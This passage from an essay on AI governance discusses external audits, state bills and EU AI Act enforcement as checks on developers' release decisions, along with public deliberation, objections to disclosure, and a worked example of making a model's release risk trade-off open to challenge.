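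Amodei wants more than voluntary checks. In June, he called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency that could block or withdraw models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He compared the system to the Federal Aviation Administration's aircraft inspections. Such an agency could decide that a risk was unacceptable even if the developer had kept all its promises, whereas OpenAI's proposal that month would have left the decision to the company.

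### Auditors and regulators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so the companies have great influence over who audits them, what the public learns and whether the auditor can question a threshold.

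State laws could make audits compulsory. Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic backed, requires them annually from 2028. A yearly audit is better suited to checking a company's procedures than its individual models, because a developer that releases a model every two months would release six between audits. If auditors can only check whether a company follows its own framework, the company has a reason to promise less in it.

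AB 1405, one of two California bills dealing with auditors, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let people report auditors for misconduct. That would make it easier to find a reputable auditor and expose a bad one, but it would not give auditors any say over how much risk a company accepts.

SB 813, as introduced in 2025, went further by having the state attorney general approve private bodies that would set standards and certify AI developers against them. Certification would be voluntary, but certified developers would have a defence if sued over an injury or damage. The bodies could reject a company's threshold as too lax because they would apply their own standards. But if developers paid for certification and could choose between several bodies, the most lenient one might attract the most customers. The attorney general would have to watch for this and withdraw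 approval when it happened.

The European Union gives its regulator more direct power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, mainly through its AI Office. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

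The Commission chooses these experts, so they don't depend on the developer for work. The Commission can also examine more than whether a company followed its own framework. The main gap is that the EU has set no numerical limit on risk, so the Commission would have to explain in each case why a company's criteria were too weak.

The public would see only part of that argument, because the Commission must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Companies that build products on a model can file a formal complaint about its developer, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a danger. People who are only exposed to the risk would probably need to persuade a scientist, a company or a politician to take up their case.

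### Hard choices and channels for dissent

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, who described Waymo's critics, have worked out where ordinary objections might enter. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the later version of their paper, borrows the idea of a hard choice from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice, the choice between options matters a great deal, but neither is better overall and they are not equal. For instance, a strict filter on biology questions may protect the public but frustrate students. Chang wrote about individuals, but Dobbe and colleagues apply the idea to groups whose members have different interests and unequal power, which makes the choice political.

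Dobbe and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a developer might not know what "safe" means. The developer may not yet have learned a standard that people already agree on, and more data will help with that. But if people haven't agreed on a standard, there is none to find in the data, and the people affected have to work one out. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to give them a channel for doing so at each of four stages.

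| Stage | Dilemma | What people affected might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | Including enough people while still reaching a decision | Whom is the system for, and who else will it affect? |
| Choosing what the model takes into account | Leaving out something important or including something inappropriate | What will the model ignore about us, and what will it assume? |
| Setting its goals and testing it | Meeting the specification and working safely in practice | What could go wrong outside the laboratory? |
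| Putting it into use | Leaving the system or trying to change it | Can we refuse to take part, and will anyone consider our proposals? |

They are particularly interested in dissent, which they define as feedback that challenges the basis of an existing agreement. A survey that asks people to rate a chatbot from one to five stars leaves little room for dissent, because someone who thinks the company shouldn't have built the chatbot can only give it one star. If dissent persists and nobody can reach agreement, they want it to remain possible not to build the system.

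A dispute in the 2020 paper shows how much can depend on a setting that looks technical. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's face-recognition system, Rekognition, to compare members of Congress with a collection of arrest photographs. The system wrongly matched some members, 40% of whom were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the required confidence level too low for such a sensitive task. A higher setting would wrongly match fewer people but miss more genuine matches. Amazon could recommend a setting and its customers could choose one, but the people in the photographs had no say. A handful of American cities instead banned their own agencies from using face recognition.

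The approach fits the most capable AI models less well. People can delete a face-recognition app they dislike, but they cannot opt out of an epidemic that an AI model helped to cause. For bystanders, a chance to be heard therefore matters more than a right to leave. They are also much harder to represent, because they include almost everyone alive. Dobbe and colleagues recognise the tension between including people and reaching a decision, but give no rule for when a developer has heard enough.

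They insist on keeping open the option not to build, which is a useful test of how developers frame the question. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the question was "not just *whether* to build AI", but also how, and argues that the right choices can change the size of the risk. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to take this position, since Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if careful work can bring the risk down to an acceptable level. Even if Amodei is right about how much care can achieve, a consultation that covered only how to build would leave out anyone who objects to building at all.

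### Trials of public deliberation

One of the best-documented trials with an AI developer is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the wider population, wrote 1,127 statements proposing rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The organisers used Polis, an online tool that groups people who vote alike and identifies statements different groups support.

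About half of the public's rules overlapped with Anthropic's own. The company trained an experimental model on the public's rules, and it performed about as well as one trained on Anthropic's and showed less social bias in tests. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from the exercise to the rules for its Claude 3 models, so public deliberation had a small effect on a product that millions of people used.

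The exercise was about how a chatbot should behave, which is easier to agree on than how much danger to accept. Anthropic also left out statements that divided the groups. This is a sensible way to write rules that most people can accept, but it removes the disagreements that matter most when setting a limit on risk. If half the participants would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster and half would accept only 1 in a million, they have no common answer.

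Other trials have involved fewer people and more discussion. In November 2023, at the time of the UK government's AI Safety Summit, the campaign group Connected by Data brought together 11 members of the British public for a People's Panel on AI. They heard from experts, discussed the evidence and made recommendations. In early 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the EU Council, a panel of 60 Belgians chosen by lottery discussed AI over three weekends. Both panels showed that people without technical training can deliberate about AI, but the panels were advisory, and no developer had to change a threshold because of them.

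Deliberation can have more influence when the people in power have promised to respond. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which began work in 2016, had 99 randomly selected members and a judge as chair. It recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee then examined the recommendations, and voters removed the ban in a 2018 referendum. A similar assembly on AI could recommend a limit on risk, but it would need a government or regulator willing to consider the recommendation and able to impose the limit.

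### Objections to letting outsiders in

The most serious objection to disclosure is that it might help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues let developers black out dangerous parts of a sample question, such as the name of a pathogen. A developer can also show the full details to an independent body, such as a government testing institute, which then publishes a statement about what it saw. These measures answer most of the objection for tests. The objection applies even less to value choices, because a company can reveal how many deaths it is prepared to risk without teaching anyone to make a weapon.

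Trade secrets raise a similar problem. A company may have good commercial reasons to hide the prompts and tools that bring out a model's best performance, and an independent body could inspect those too. The company seems to have less reason to hide why it chose a particular limit on harm to the public, unless the explanation would reveal confidential sales forecasts. If the limit does rest on such forecasts, the public has a particular interest in knowing that.

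The risk of delay is a stronger objection to public deliberation than to disclosure. McCaslin and colleagues found that a developer could report on many of their criteria in a few sentences, whereas a public assembly can take months. Holding an assembly for every model would keep people waiting for useful products and might favour less careful competitors. An assembly could instead set general limits once a year, before the models they would cover were ready.

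Waiting for certainty also has a downside. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes the Collingridge dilemma. People can change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, it has become so entrenched that changing it is expensive.

Organised interests may also take over a process meant for the public. Carvão and colleagues summarise the economist George Stigler's argument that companies with much at stake try harder to influence rules than consumers who each have little at stake. Companies can have this influence even without bribery, because their experts may know more than anyone else involved. McCaslin and colleagues consulted people familiar with the tests at major AI companies and changed or removed criteria that reviewers considered sensitive. That probably made their standard safer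 and more practical, but the public had no equivalent opportunity to ask for stricter criteria.

Choosing participants by lottery makes it harder for a company or campaign group to pack an assembly, but the organisers can still influence the result through the question they ask or the experts they invite. Publishing the briefing materials and letting opposing groups choose some of the speakers would help limit that influence.

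Finally, a company can consult people and then do what it had already planned. This may be worse than not consulting them, because the company can claim public support it never had. Requiring the company to answer each main objection in public would make it more embarrassing to ignore them, and a Defeater Card could record the answers. But objectors have real influence only if someone other than the company can change or suspend the decision.

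### Rewriting "the model is safe to release"

To see how a developer could make a release decision easier to challenge, suppose a company has built a model that is good at finding flaws in software. The short version of its safety claim is "the model is safe to release", and the table contains a longer version.

| Part of the claim | What the invented company publishes |
|---|---|
| Evidence | With its safeguards on, a year of general release would add about 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a cyberattack costing other people $2 billion. Our testers' estimates ranged from 0.2 to 1.5 points. |
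| Weighing | Compared with a restricted release, we expect general release to give users $40 million more in benefits and to cause $8 million more in expected harm. We count each dollar of harm to other people as heavily as three dollars of benefit to users. |
| Rejected alternative | We could have restricted the model to approved security teams for the year, which would have added only 0.1 points. Two of our six testers recommended this. |
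| Who decided | Our chief executive decided on 3 March. Her pay depends partly on sales. Nobody who would bear the risk took part. |
| How to object | Anyone can write to the review panel by 2 April. Its members do not work for us. They will publish their answer within 30 days and can restrict the model in the meantime. |

Readers can check the reasoning. General release adds 0.4 percentage points more risk than restricted release, and 0.4% of $2 billion is $8 million. Weighted three times as heavily as the benefit, that harm comes to $24 million, which is less than the $40 million benefit. Someone who weights harm to other people more than five times as heavily as benefits to users should prefer the restricted release.

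A security researcher could accept the company's weighting but dispute its evidence. If the highest estimate of 1.5 points were correct, general release would cause $28 million more in expected harm than the restricted release. The company's weighting triples that to $84 million, enough for its own method to favour restriction. A hospital might object that a dollar figure leaves out patients who could die while its computers were down. If the company had said only that "the model is safe to release", none of these people could have found the step they disagreed with.

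Carvão and colleagues take a similar approach in their tool for analysing AI bills. They argue that no such analysis can be neutral, so its value choices should be "visible, documented, and contestable". They publish their scoring criteria and weights so users can decide whether they share those priorities. Barrett and colleagues' proposal includes something similar to the line about the rejected alternative, since it asks decision-makers to justify the question they set out to answer.

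The numbers in the longer claim may look more reliable than they are, and nobody can yet estimate the chance of a rare catastrophe well. A company that could not produce a credible figure should admit this and explain why it went ahead anyway. A company's lawyers might also object to a document showing that it knowingly accepted harm to other people. A law could protect companies from being penalised merely for stating the trade-off, while leaving them liable for the harm itself.

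The review panel matters most to an objector, because without it the company would only explain its decision more clearly. The panel's independence would depend on who chose and paid its members. A regulator could appoint them and fund the panel through a fee on all developers, so that no company paid its reviewers directly.
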